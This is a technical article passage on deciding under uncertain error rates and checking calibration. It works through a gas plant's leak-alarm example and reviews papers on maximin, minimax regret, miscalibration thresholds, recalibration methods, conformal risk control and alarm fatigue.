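One policy dominates another if it never costs more at any F in the range and costs less at some F. Both alarm policies dominate keeping the plant shut, so the operator can discard that option without using any probabilities. Neither alarm policy dominates the other, because shutting down is cheaper at the bottom of the range and more expensive at the top.

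Under the maximin rule, the controller chooses the policy with the best worst case. At the plant, it would ignore alarms, because doing so costs at most 24 on average, while shutting down could cost 53.

Regret is the extra loss from the chosen policy compared with the policy that would have been best had the true rates been known. A controller that shuts down at every alarm has a regret of 29.0 if F is 5%, while one that ignores alarms has a regret of 12.9 if F is 0.8%. The minimax regret rule is to pick the policy whose worst regret is smallest, which again means ignoring alarms.

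The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that F is at most 3%. Shutting down has a worst-case cost of 33.1, so ignoring alarms is still the maximin choice. But the worst-case regret is 9.1 for shutting down and 12.9 for ignoring alarms, so shutting down is now the minimax regret choice.

The answer therefore depends heavily on where the range ends. Maximin favours shutting down only if the top of the range is below 2.09%. Minimax regret favours it if the midpoint is below 2.09%, which, with the bottom at 0.8%, means a top below about 3.4%. Uncertainty about H matters much less. If H can be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99, the worst regrets become 32.5 and 14.8, and both rules still favour ignoring alarms.

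A controller that shuts down at a randomly chosen 31% of alarms can lower its worst regret to 8.9, which occurs at both ends of the range. But operators of dangerous plants are unlikely to accept a rule that ignores alarms at random.

### Before the alarm or after it

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes a doctor who knows only that a patient's probability of illness lies in some range. If the doctor must choose one treatment without randomising, the minimax-regret choice is the aggressive treatment when the midpoint of the range is above the ordinary threshold.

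At the plant, an F between 0.8% and 5% puts the probability of a leak after an alarm between 1.8% and 10.2%. The midpoint is 6.0%, above the threshold of 4.2%, so the controller should shut down. This is the opposite of the policy that the same rule chose for the same plant:

| | Policy for a thousand shifts | One alarm that has sounded |
|---|---|---|
| Worst cost of shutting down | 53.0 | 1 |
| Worst cost of running | 24 | 2.45 |
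| Worst regret of shutting down | 29.0 | 0.57 |
| Worst regret of running | 12.9 | 1.45 |
| Choice under either rule | Ignore alarms | Shut down |

The reversal happens because a bad sensor sounds more often. With an F of 5%, the sensor gives about 51 alarms per thousand shifts, and shutting down wastes 0.57 each time. With an F of 0.8%, it gives only about 9, and ignoring them wastes 1.45 each time. The calculation for a single alarm leaves out these frequencies. An engineer who averages hazard probabilities without treating the alarm as evidence about the sensor makes a similar mistake.

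Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, call this kind of reversal time inconsistency. It cannot happen to someone who starts with a single probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. They also find that the best worst-case choice can depend on what kind of adversary the decision-maker imagines. An alarm does not change the sensor's false-alarm rate, so an operator who uses either rule should apply it once to choose a policy and have the controller follow that policy.

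### A threshold for probabilities that may be wrong

Some controllers receive a probability rather than just an alarm, and the operator knows only roughly how far off it can be. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) asks what threshold to use in that case. In its example, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 5%, and a model estimates a patient's risk at 4%. The doctor will regret not treating the patient if the model underestimates risk, but will regret lowering the threshold and treating if the model overestimates it.

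Rothblum and Yona assume only that the calibration error is at most α. They measure regret against the best fixed threshold in hindsight, and look for the threshold with the smallest worst regret over every model and population that fits the assumption. If every stated probability is within α of the observed frequency, and t is the ordinary threshold, the answer is:

| Ordinary threshold t | Threshold with the smallest worst regret |
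|---|---|
| Below α/2 | 0 |
| α/2 to α | 2t − α |
| α to 1 − α | t |
| 1 − α to 1 − α/2 | 2t − (1 − α) |
| Above 1 − α/2 | 1 |

The first step of the proof is that the worst case always includes a model that gives everyone the same probability. If this probability is just below the chosen threshold j, nobody receives treatment although the true risk could be as high as j + α, and the regret is proportional to j + α − t. If it is just above j, everyone receives treatment although the true risk could be as low as j − α, and the regret is proportional to t − j + α. Raising j increases the first regret and reduces the second, and the two are equal when j = t.

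This balance changes near zero because a true risk cannot be negative, so the regret from needless treatment is at most t. Setting j + α − t equal to t gives the lower threshold, 2t − α.

The ordinary threshold is therefore right unless one error is much worse than the other. If α is five percentage points, the threshold changes only when one error does more than 19 times as much harm as the other. At the plant, a missed leak wastes 23 times as much as a needless shutdown, so the threshold would fall from 4.2% to 3.3%, and an estimate of 3.5% would lead to a shutdown. If α were above 8.3 points, the controller would shut the plant down whatever the estimate.

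The adjustment helps only modestly at the plant. With an α of five points, it lowers the worst regret from 1.2 shutdown costs per decision to 1.0. A controller that always shuts down already has that guarantee, because a needless shutdown wastes at most one shutdown cost.

Rothblum and Yona also solve the problem when α limits only the average error across all cases. A few probabilities may then be very wrong, so the threshold moves further. When t is below α, the threshold is 1 + α − α/t, or the lowest available value if the formula gives a negative number. With an average error of up to five points, the plant's controller would trigger a shutdown at almost any probability.

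### The test on brain-injury patients

They tested these thresholds on trial records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. A logistic regression fitted to 80% of the records predicted deaths fairly well in the rest and was well calibrated overall.

Rothblum and Yona created miscalibration by training models on between 20% and 80% of the records. They then adjusted the thresholds, assuming average errors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They measured net benefit, which counts correct treatments and subtracts a penalty for needless ones, and averaged it over all ordinary thresholds from 0 to 1. With little training data, the adjusted thresholds improved on the ordinary ones. With more training data, assuming a large error lost much of the model's benefit.

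A second test used patients who had been short of oxygen and a model trained without that information. The model was much less well calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds doctors would have done better without it. Adjusting the threshold for an average error of 0.2 removed nearly all of this harm.

Over 100 random splits of the data, the version for maximum error often reduced net benefit, even when Rothblum and Yona set α to the model's actual maximum error, while the version for average error brought a small gain. Few patients had high predicted risks, so the largest errors tended to occur among them. Those errors also changed decisions about low-risk patients, for whom the model worked well.

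The experiment supports adjusting the threshold when a model is poorly calibrated, but an operator has to choose α before seeing the outcomes. If α is too small, the adjustment does nothing, and if it is too large, it discards useful predictions.

### When the ordinary threshold is good enough

The published version, *Decision-Making Under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2023), reframes the problem around demographic groups for which a model may be less well calibrated. Later papers mostly narrow the range of cases that need a worst-case threshold.

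The adjustment assumes that nobody knows whether the probabilities are too high or too low. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that if an engineer can estimate the observed frequency for each stated probability, correcting the probabilities removes the regret from miscalibration. Moving the threshold to match has the same effect. For example, if a controller's estimates were always twice the true frequency, the plant could use a threshold of 8.3% instead of 4.2%.

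Even uncorrected errors may do no harm. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which the average calibration error is 0.2 but the decision-maker loses nothing, because each prediction and its observed frequency are on the same side of the threshold. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies language-model agents that choose between continuing a task and escalating it, proves that the expected regret at the cost-based threshold is at most L times the average error in the probability. If the plant's estimates were off by two percentage points on average, the expected regret would be at most 0.48 per decision.

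That limit does not hold at other thresholds. In the paper's counterexample, an error of 0.02 produces a regret of 0.26 because the threshold is far from the one the costs imply.

In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) ask what kind of calibration makes it safe to trust a forecast. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case expected benefit across all patterns of true frequencies that fit what the decision-maker knows about the forecast's calibration. Trusting the forecast is the best policy by this standard if the forecast has exact decision calibration. At the plant, this would mean that the average predicted leak probability matched the share of real leaks, both among cases where the controller shut the plant down and among cases where it let the plant run. Individual predictions could still be wrong, as long as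 the errors cancelled within each group.

One test compared a cautious rule with trusting the forecast in decisions about bicycle hire and house purchases, using forecasts with a weaker guarantee. With ordinary data, the cautious rule gave benefits that were 2% lower for bicycles (0.463 against 0.474) and 4% lower for houses (0.207 against 0.216). With outcomes altered to make trusting the forecast as harmful as the guarantee allowed, the cautious rule gave benefits that were 5% higher for bicycles (0.412 against 0.393) and 7% higher for houses (0.166 against 0.155).

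A guarantee may also need a stronger measure of calibration than the operator has. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that a monitoring system misses a critical event, but computing the bound requires knowing the largest calibration error at any level of uncertainty. An operator who has measured only the average error can't use it to compute the bound.

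### Good on average, with a limit on the worst case

An operator who trusts a prior somewhat but not completely can use the restricted Bayes rule, also called the Hodges-Lehmann rule. It minimises the average loss under the best available prior while keeping the loss in every possible state within a limit. A loose enough limit gives the ordinary Bayesian answer, and the tightest achievable limit gives the minimax answer.

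Bayram and Gezici, in *On the Restricted Neyman-Pearson Approach for Composite Hypothesis-Testing*, apply the idea to detectors with a fixed limit on false alarms. Their rule maximises the average hit rate while keeping the hit rate for every type of signal above a minimum. In their example, a signal is either positive or negative, and an estimate from past data puts the chance of a positive signal at 90%. A detector that relies entirely on this estimate finds only 39% of the negative signals.

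The first improvements in the worst case lower the average hit rate only slightly. With false alarms limited to 20%, raising the minimum hit rate from 44% to 47% lowers the average from 80.0% to 79.2%, while raising it from 60% to 64% lowers the average from 70.3% to 67.2%. Bayram and Gezici prove that the average always falls faster as the minimum rises, so an operator can often get some protection against a wrong prior without lowering the average much.

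Suppose the plant's operator uses the prior based on similar sensors, which gives an average F of 1.7%. Shutting down at every alarm then costs 19.7 per thousand shifts on average, but 53.0 if F is 5%. If the operator limits the worst-case cost to 40, the controller can shut down at only about 55% of alarms, chosen at random, and the average cost rises to 21.7. With only two policies to mix, each unit cut from the worst-case cost raises the average cost by the same amount. A controller with an adjustable trigger would have more ways to limit the worst case.

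In *Joint Detection and Decoding in the Presence of Prior Information with Uncertainty*, Bayram, Dulek and Gezici instead minimise a weighted sum of the average error and the worst error, with limits on false alarms and misses. They simulate a sensor that signals when a temperature is too high or too low. When the estimated share of "too high" signals is 90%, the estimate affects the result only if its weight exceeds 0.55. The plant's operator would need even more confidence in the prior. If the operator weighted the average cost of 19.7 against the worst cost of 53.0, shutting down would be better than ignoring alarms only if the average had a weight above 0.87.

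### Several priors at once

An operator may have several priors instead of a range for F, and no good reason to choose one of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for this case, from *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, is to calculate each option's expected utility under every prior, then pick the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Another is that mixing both options with the same certain outcome does not change which is better. Ordinary expected utility theory is stricter, because it requires this for mixing with any third option, even an uncertain one. They prove that anyone who satisfies their full list of conditions chooses as if by this rule, with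 some set of priors.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects the rule to dominance. An option is objectively better if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. When the priors disagree, this comparison doesn't rank the options, and a person who still has to choose can pick the one whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Shutting down at every alarm has an expected cost per thousand shifts of 27.8 under a uniform prior, 25.0 under the Jeffreys prior and 19.7 under the prior based on similar sensors. Ignoring alarms has an expected cost of 24 under all three. The policy with the lower expected cost therefore depends on the prior, so neither is objectively better. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects the policy with the lowest worst-case expected cost, which is ignoring alarms, at 24 against 27.8. Minimax regret narrowly favours shutting down, which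 has a worst regret of 3.8, against 4.3 for ignoring alarms.

The timing problem also remains. Once an alarm has sounded, running the plant has an expected loss of up to 1.24 under these priors, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule switches to shutting down.

### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

Bayesians object that maximin and minimax regret ignore usable evidence, because neither rule considers how plausible each F within the range is. At the plant, both rules reject shutdowns because F might be 5%, even though a sensor with that F would give four or fewer false alarms in 200 quiet shifts only about 3% of the time.

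The objection holds for rules that use only the ends of a range, but a minimax rule can also use data. Dominitz and Manski follow the statistician Abraham Wald in judging a whole procedure before the data arrive. For each possible truth, they multiply the loss from a wrong decision by how often the data would lead to one. Suppose the plant's operator plans to watch 200 quiet shifts and then shut down at alarms only if there were three or fewer false alarms. With H still fixed at 0.909, the worst regret of this plan is about 2.1 per thousand shifts, whatever F is. A cutoff of four gives 2.6. Both are far below the 12.9 for ignoring alarms regardless of the data, and neither plan requires a prior. The plant recorded four false alarms, one above the better plan's cutoff, so an operator following that plan would ignore its alarms.

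A second objection is that a controller following a worst-case rule can reject free information. Grünwald and Halpern consider someone who knows the overall probability of an event but nothing about how an observation relates to it. Whatever they observe, the probability of the event could then be anything from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this widening dilation.

Suppose the plant's engineers connect a new instrument with completely unknown error rates. Whether it sounds or stays silent, the probability of a leak could then be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the controller applies maximin after each reading, it shuts the plant down in every shift, at a cost of 1,000 per thousand shifts instead of 24, so the operator would pay to have the instrument removed. A Bayesian never has this problem because, by a theorem of I. J. Good's, free information cannot raise the expected cost under the decision-maker's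 own prior. Choosing the policy before any reading also avoids the problem, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that the best worst-case policy is then to ignore the instrument.

Defenders of worst-case rules reply that Good's theorem is only as useful as the prior. If the prior was made up for convenience, a low expected loss under it is little evidence that losses will be low in the real plant. Grünwald and Halpern show that with small samples, flat priors, including the uniform and Jeffreys priors, can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the data.

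In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, a Bayesian knows the event's overall probability p and puts a uniform prior on the link between a signal and the event. After seeing both occur together once, the Bayesian gives the event a probability of 4p/(p + 3) when the signal next appears. If p is 45%, this is 52%, so the Bayesian predicts the event. If the signal is actually unrelated to the event, that prediction is wrong 55% of the time, while someone who ignored the signal would predict no event and be wrong 45% of the time. Grünwald and Halpern accept that the advantage of ignoring the signal disappears as data accumulate, and that minimax may not be the right standard for judging it.

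Using a range still requires the operator to judge how bad the sensor could plausibly be. Lowering the top of the plant's range from 5% to 3% reverses the minimax regret policy, just as changing the prior reverses the Bayesian one. For the plant, the most useful evidence would be the records of similar sensors, which could justify a lower top for the range or a better prior.

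## Calibrating the cost model and checking it against what happened

Once the plant's controller is running, engineers can use its alarms to test the cost model. The plug-in model gives a 4.5% probability of a leak after an alarm. If engineers inspect the pipes for years and find leaks behind only 2% of alarms, the model is wrong.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram makes this comparison across a range of probabilities. An engineer sorts past predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plots how often the event happened in each bin against the average predicted probability. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce an early set of such figures, published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that put its chance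 between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were too low.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. In a worked example by Silva Filho and colleagues, 30 predictions fall into five bins and the ECE is 0.187. The worst bin has a gap of 0.48, because its seven predictions average 77% but the event happened in only two of the seven cases. Some engineers report the largest gap instead of the average, although it can come from a bin with a single case.

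For a rare hazard, the average can hide a large error exactly where the decision turns. Suppose two leak-prediction models each cover 10,000 shifts, of which 10 contain a leak. Both correctly give 9,900 of the shifts a probability of 0.02%. They differ only in the probability they give to the other 100 shifts, which contain eight leaks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability in the 100 shifts | 3% | 30% |
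| Observed frequency | 8% | 8% |
| ECE over all 10,000 shifts | 0.05 points | 0.22 points |
| Action at a threshold of 4.2% | Run | Shut down |
| Cost in the 100 shifts | 192 | 100 |

Model A leads to the wrong action in all 100 shifts and wastes 92 units, even though its ECE is only 0.05 percentage points. Model B's error is more than four times as large, but the model wastes nothing because 30% and 8% are both above the threshold.

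The ECE can also change sharply when the predictions barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two cases, one where the event always happens and one where it never does. A model that gives both a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second, the ECE rises to almost 0.5, even though these predictions are slightly better. Sorting the predictions into bins doesn't fix this, because the ECE is then either zero or almost 0.5, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

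### What calibration promises a decision-maker

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives to anyone who acts on the probabilities. "No surprises" means that the loss the decision-maker expects equals the average loss that follows. If the plant's 4.5% is calibrated and the controller ignores 1,000 alarms, it should expect a total loss of about 1,090 from leaks, and that will be the average result. "No regrets" means that no other rule based on the same probabilities has a lower expected loss. Both guarantees hold whatever losses are assigned to the errors, so a change in L moves the threshold but gives no reason to recalibrate.

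The second guarantee compares only rules that use just the stated probability. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) points out that a predictor which ignores its observations and always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated. At the plant, it would give every shift a leak probability of 0.1%. The controller would never shut the plant down, and no other rule using only that probability would do better, although taking the ignored alarm into account might have saved money.

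Perfect calibration is also more than a single decision needs. Decision calibration requires only that the cost a model predicts for its chosen actions agrees with the cost that follows. This is the "no surprises" guarantee for one set of costs, but it can miss mistaken shutdowns. A shutdown costs 1 whether or not there is a leak, so a controller that shuts down at every alarm predicts its own costs perfectly even if every alarm is false. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) describes the same effect in a wind-farm example, where switching the turbines off has a constant cost, so the gap between predicted and actual cost is zero. To find mistaken shutdowns, an operator also has to check the predicted cost of the option not taken.

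Calibration decision loss (CDL) measures failures of the "no regrets" guarantee. For one decision problem, it is the average amount someone could save by reinterpreting the same probabilities in the best possible way. An operator of Model A who learned to read "3%" as 8% would save 92 units over 10,000 shifts, while an operator of Model B could save nothing by reinterpreting its probabilities. The full CDL is the largest average saving across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

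Gopalan and Hu relate it to the average error:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

With an ECE of 0.05, the worst possible loss can range from 0.0025 to 0.1. It is near the top of that range when the model gives every case the same slightly wrong probability, because a single threshold can then make every decision wrong. It is near the bottom when the predictions are spread out and each is slightly too high, because any threshold then leads to wrong decisions only for the few predictions near it. The plant's controller gives every alarm the same probability, so its worst possible loss is near the top.

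### Measuring it from a finite record

Neither the ECE nor the full CDL can serve as an exact test when a model gives many different probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, every prediction is a slightly different number, so someone looking back could match each number to the outcome that followed it and appear to improve the decisions greatly. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true value is zero.

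Gopalan and colleagues prove that an engineer can estimate the CDL efficiently by restricting the allowed corrections so that a higher stated probability always receives an equal or higher corrected one. If the only restriction is that similar probabilities receive similar corrections, no finite sample is enough to estimate the CDL.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that the first restriction misses some faults. The objection holds for a model whose higher probabilities sometimes go with lower risk, but their own example, systematic overconfidence, seems wrong because a rising curve can correct it. They propose rounding each probability to a coarse grid before acting on it, so that many cases share the same value. The error in their measure shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, compared with the cube root for a binned ECE, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about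 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times. In most of the settings they tested, their measure also varied least between samples.

These results are less useful for rare, expensive hazards than they appear. The measures assume payoffs between 0 and 1, while the plant's costs run from 0 to 24. A CDL of 0.01 would be low, and confirming it would take roughly 10,000 cases. But it would still permit a loss of 0.24 per shift, or 240 per thousand shifts, which is ten times the cost of ignoring the sensor. An operator with one known decision to make should measure the loss for that decision. At the plant, this means checking whether leaks cause more or less than 4.2% of alarms, because the controller gives only one probability after an alarm.

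### Weather models that scored alike and decided differently

Raeth and Ludwig tested whether the standard scores for forecast quality predict the quality of decisions. They compared the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts for 2021 with those of ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. The two scored about equally well at forecasting temperature 15 days ahead. They then gave both sets of forecasts to simulated farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, varying the temperature at which the crop dies and the relative cost of false alarms and missed frosts.

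For hardy crops, the machine-learning model's gap between predicted and actual cost was up to 19% smaller than the other model's, and its decisions cost up to 15% less. For crops that die in milder cold, its gap was up to 15% larger and its decisions cost up to 11% more. Decisions about heat warnings showed a similar reversal. The two models differed little in decisions about how much wind power to promise, possibly because that task depends on the whole range of wind speeds rather than one part of it.

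The cost functions were invented, and Raeth and Ludwig checked each model against a different record of the actual weather, which may account for some of the difference. Their measure of the cost gap also reflects more than calibration, because they calculate the gap between predicted and actual cost for each forecast before averaging. Suppose the plant ignores an alarm that has exactly a 4.5% chance of being real. The predicted cost is 1.09 and the actual cost is either 0 or 24, so the average gap is about 2.1 even though the probability is perfect. An operator should average the predicted and actual costs over a group of alarms before comparing them. The finding about actual costs doesn't depend on how the gap is calculated, and it is the stronger evidence that an engineer should choose a model by testing it on the decision it will serve.

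### Repairing the probabilities

If the probabilities are wrong, the engineer can often correct them without changing the model. Most methods need a set of cases the model was not trained on, each with the model's predicted probability and the actual outcome.

**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. In its most useful form it works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p):

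new log-odds = w × old log-odds + b

The engineer chooses the w and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Changing b raises or lowers all the probabilities, and changing w spreads them out or pulls them together. Because there are only two numbers to fit, a fairly small set of records is enough, but it must include real hazards as well as cases with no hazard. Silva Filho and colleagues warn against applying the S-curve directly to probabilities instead of log-odds, because the curve then pushes them away from the middle. It cannot repair an overconfident model that way, and it can make a calibrated one worse. They recommend beta calibration, which adds a third number and can push probabilities either away from the middle or toward it. No method of this kind can fit a complicated pattern of errors, however.

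**Temperature scaling** is simpler still. It divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature, and has no b. This suits a model that is too confident in both directions, because a T above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. It works poorly for rare hazards, where a temperature of 2 would turn the plant's 4.5% into 18%. It also cannot lower all the probabilities together. If the model gives 8% where 4% is right, the temperature that fixes this also raises 60% to 63%.

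**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher stated probability should never mean a lower risk. The engineer sorts the cases by stated probability and calculates how often the hazard occurred at each level. If the frequency falls from one group to the next, they merge the two groups and use the average. They repeat this until the frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises. For example, if four equal groups of alarms have leak frequencies of 1%, 4%, 2% and 9%, the middle two merge and the corrected probabilities are 1%, 3%, 3% and 9%.

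Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this staircase does nearly as well as the best rising correction for every possible set of costs. The operator can therefore revise C or L without refitting it. However, a staircase has many steps to estimate, and the lowest is often exactly zero because no hazard happened to occur there. A controller that assigns zero probability to a leak will ignore it however large L is, so engineers usually replace zero with a small positive number. The method also treats merged cases as identical, and it fails if the true risk decreases as the stated probability rises.

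**Correcting for a changed base rate** requires only the old and new base rates, not new outcomes. The engineer takes the odds of a hazard given an alarm, multiplies them by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose someone calibrated the plant's sensor on equal numbers of staged leaks and quiet shifts, so that an alarm meant a leak 97.9% of the time. In service the odds of a leak before any alarm are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the engineer divides the odds after an alarm by 999, which brings the probability of a leak back to 4.5%.

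This correction is exact as long as H and F stay the same. It fails if leaks in service are harder to detect than those in the calibration set, or if the site is foggier. It also fails if the operator estimates the new base rate by counting alarms, since a rise in false alarms would then look like a rise in leaks.

### Setting a trigger with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal risk control leaves the probabilities alone and chooses a trigger level instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) as a way to limit the average of a loss such as the miss rate, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to errors in medical summaries, gives the rule in full. For the miss rate of a leak sensor, it works like this. The engineer tests n leaks and counts how many the sensor would miss at each trigger level. The engineer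 then picks the least sensitive level at which

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the permitted miss rate

The extra 1 allows for the sensor missing the next leak. With the plant's 20 test leaks, a trigger that misses none supports a limit of 1/21, or 4.8%, and a trigger that misses one supports a limit of 9.5%. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 test leaks.

The conformal limit of 4.8% from 20 leaks is lower than the 17% that Rava and Gang's method could support, but it is an average over all the sets of test leaks the engineer might have drawn. An unlucky set can produce a trigger that misses more than 4.8% of leaks. Rava and Gang's limit holds with high probability for the particular rule the engineer installs.

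The guarantee also requires that shuffling the next leak in with the test leaks would make no statistical difference. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this condition. Staged test leaks and drifting sensors are obvious ways this can happen.

A further condition is that making the trigger more sensitive must never increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) relies on this to limit the share of lung nodules that a scanner's software misses. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) extends the approach to automated controllers by ranking their decision rules from least to most conservative, and adds that the most conservative rule must meet the limit in every case. For a plant, staying shut is such a rule.

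Misses satisfy the condition, but total cost does not, because a more sensitive trigger also causes more false alarms. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) states that the standard guarantee can then fail arbitrarily badly, and it offers a correction for methods whose answer changes little when the data change slightly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the excess over the limit is at most of the order of √(log m / n) for m possible settings and n cases. With ten settings and 1,000 shifts, that is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the plant's scale, 0.05 is more than the cost of a shutdown in every shift, so the bound has no practical use there.

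An operator can limit the miss rate this way, but the resulting trigger setting probably won't be the cheapest. On the rough curve assumed for the plant's sensor, holding the miss rate to 5% costs more than twice as much as the cheapest setting.

### When the model needs more than recalibration

Recalibration gives the same corrected probability to every case with the same stated probability. Suppose the plant's 3.5% is perfectly calibrated, but half of all alarms come in fog, when an alarm has a 0.5% chance of being real, and half come in clear weather, when the chance is 6.5%. The controller lets the plant run every time. It should shut the plant down for alarms in clear weather, and failing to do so raises the average loss by 0.28 per alarm. No recalibration curve can fix this, because the controller needs to know whether there is fog.

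*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* separates these two sources of regret. Calibration regret is the part that recalibration removes. Grouping regret comes from treating cases with different risks alike. If V is the variance of the true risks among cases with the same stated probability, c is their average risk and t is the threshold, the grouping regret per case at the plant is at most

(L/2) × (√(V + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

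This gives 0.29 for the fog example, just above the true figure. The formula also shows that differences in risk do the most harm when the average is close to the threshold, as it is at the plant. Calibration error usually matters more when the average is far from the threshold.

An engineer can estimate both parts before paying for a new model, the first from the calibration curve and the second by comparing hazard frequencies among recognisable subgroups. The paper tested these estimates on six language models and 14 hate speech datasets. The estimated calibration regret explained 88% of the variation in how much isotonic regression helped, while the ECE and similar measures explained very little. Isotonic regression also beat every other recalibration method tested, including newer and more elaborate ones, so there was little left to gain from a better curve.

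If grouping regret is the larger part, the engineer needs new inputs or a retrained model. Retraining gave larger gains in the same tests, but the most demanding version took about ten million times as much computing as isotonic regression. Recalibrating each subgroup separately took little computing but gave smaller gains than retraining. For the plant, that would mean keeping one probability for alarms in fog and another for alarms in clear weather.

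Retraining can also take the costs into account. In *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, Raeth and Ludwig (2026) added the cost of decisions based on the forecasts to the score that a forecasting model learns to minimise. The model then predicted the costs of frost protection more accurately. When they trained on the decision cost alone, the forecasts degenerated because nothing kept them realistic where they didn't affect the decision.

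### A procedure for the plant

The operator can put these checks into a routine:

1. **Log both options.** At each alarm, the controller records the hazard probability, the predicted cost of shutting down (1) and of running (0.85 with uniform priors), and the action it took. It also counts silent shifts, since F cannot be calculated without them.
2. **Record what happened.** Engineers inspect the pipes and write down whether there was a leak, how large it was and what it cost. They should enter "unknown" when they can't tell.
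3. **Audit both kinds of decision.** One plant has about 28 alarms a year and can inspect them all. A company with a hundred plants can inspect one in five, chosen at random, and count each as five. If engineers pick the alarms that look suspicious, they will overestimate the share of real leaks. A shutdown may hide whether its alarm was real, so the controller should also save a second instrument's reading from before the valves closed.
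4. **Compare costs by action.** For ignored alarms, the operator compares the average predicted loss with the average actual loss. For shutdowns, the cost of 1 needs checking against the accounts, and the share of real leaks needs checking against the stated probability.
5. **Update.** The operator adds the new counts to the distributions for H and F, recalculates the averages and changes the policy if the cheaper option has changed.

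These comparisons take very different lengths of time. Suppose the model uses an F of 2% and the true rate is 4%. In 450 shifts, or five months, the operator should expect 18 false alarms, compared with 9 if the model were right. Treating 15 or more as a sign that F is too low would catch the error about 80% of the time and wrongly flag a correct F about 4% of the time. Real leaks would add only about 0.4 alarms over that period, so a count of all alarms is nearly enough, even before anyone inspects a pipe. If the true F is instead 1%, there are fewer alarms to count, and a similar test needs about 1,000 shifts, or 11 months.

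Comparing costs for ignored alarms takes much longer, because the comparison depends on leaks. If the true probability of a leak after an alarm were 7% instead of 3.5%, the operator would need to inspect about 260 ignored alarms to have the same chance of noticing the difference. At one plant, that would take more than nine years.

H takes even longer to check. If the sensor detects only half as many leaks as the model assumes, five real leaks are enough to reveal the error, but at one leak per thousand shifts, that takes four and a half years. If the miss rate is 10% and the model assumes 5%, the operator needs about 170 leaks, which would take 155 years. Someone also has to find the leaks that the sensor missed, and randomly inspecting shifts with no alarm would find about one per 20,000 shifts inspected. Besides staging leaks, the operator can pool records from many plants or continuously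 compare how much gas enters and leaves the pipes.

The count of false alarms can settle the plant's decision much sooner. Suppose the engineers start from uniform priors and the original tests, then record 18 false alarms in 450 shifts. The average F rises to 3.5%, and the expected loss from running after an alarm falls to 0.60, which is comfortably low enough for the controller to keep ignoring alarms. If they record only 5, the average F falls to 1.5%, the expected loss rises to 1.34, and the controller should start shutting down.

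## When repeated false alarms cost the system its credibility

A false alarm at the plant counts as a loss of 1, for the needless shutdown. That figure leaves out any effect on how later alarms are treated. After a long run of needless shutdowns, staff who can cancel the controller's shutdowns may start doing so, and software that filters alarms may learn to do the same. This is usually called the cry-wolf effect.

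False alarms cause misses when they lead people to ignore later alarms. If people respond to only a share q of alarms, the hit rate of the whole system falls from H to qH. The plant's sensor detects 95% of leaks, but if staff cancel half of all shutdowns, the plant is protected in only 47.5% of leaks. The system's miss rate rises from 5% to 52.5%, although the sensor is as good as before.

How much this matters depends on the cost of a leak relative to a shutdown. With the plug-in estimates, acting on every alarm saves 1.87 per thousand shifts, so cancelling half the shutdowns at random would lose only about 0.9. If a leak cost 1,000 times as much as a shutdown, the same cancellations would lose about 465.

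### The shepherd boy's best threshold

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the cost-loss rule. In its version of Aesop's fable, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they answer the boy's call, and an unstopped wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each. Answering a call therefore costs $60 (C) and an unstopped wolf costs $600 (L), so the boy should call whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%.

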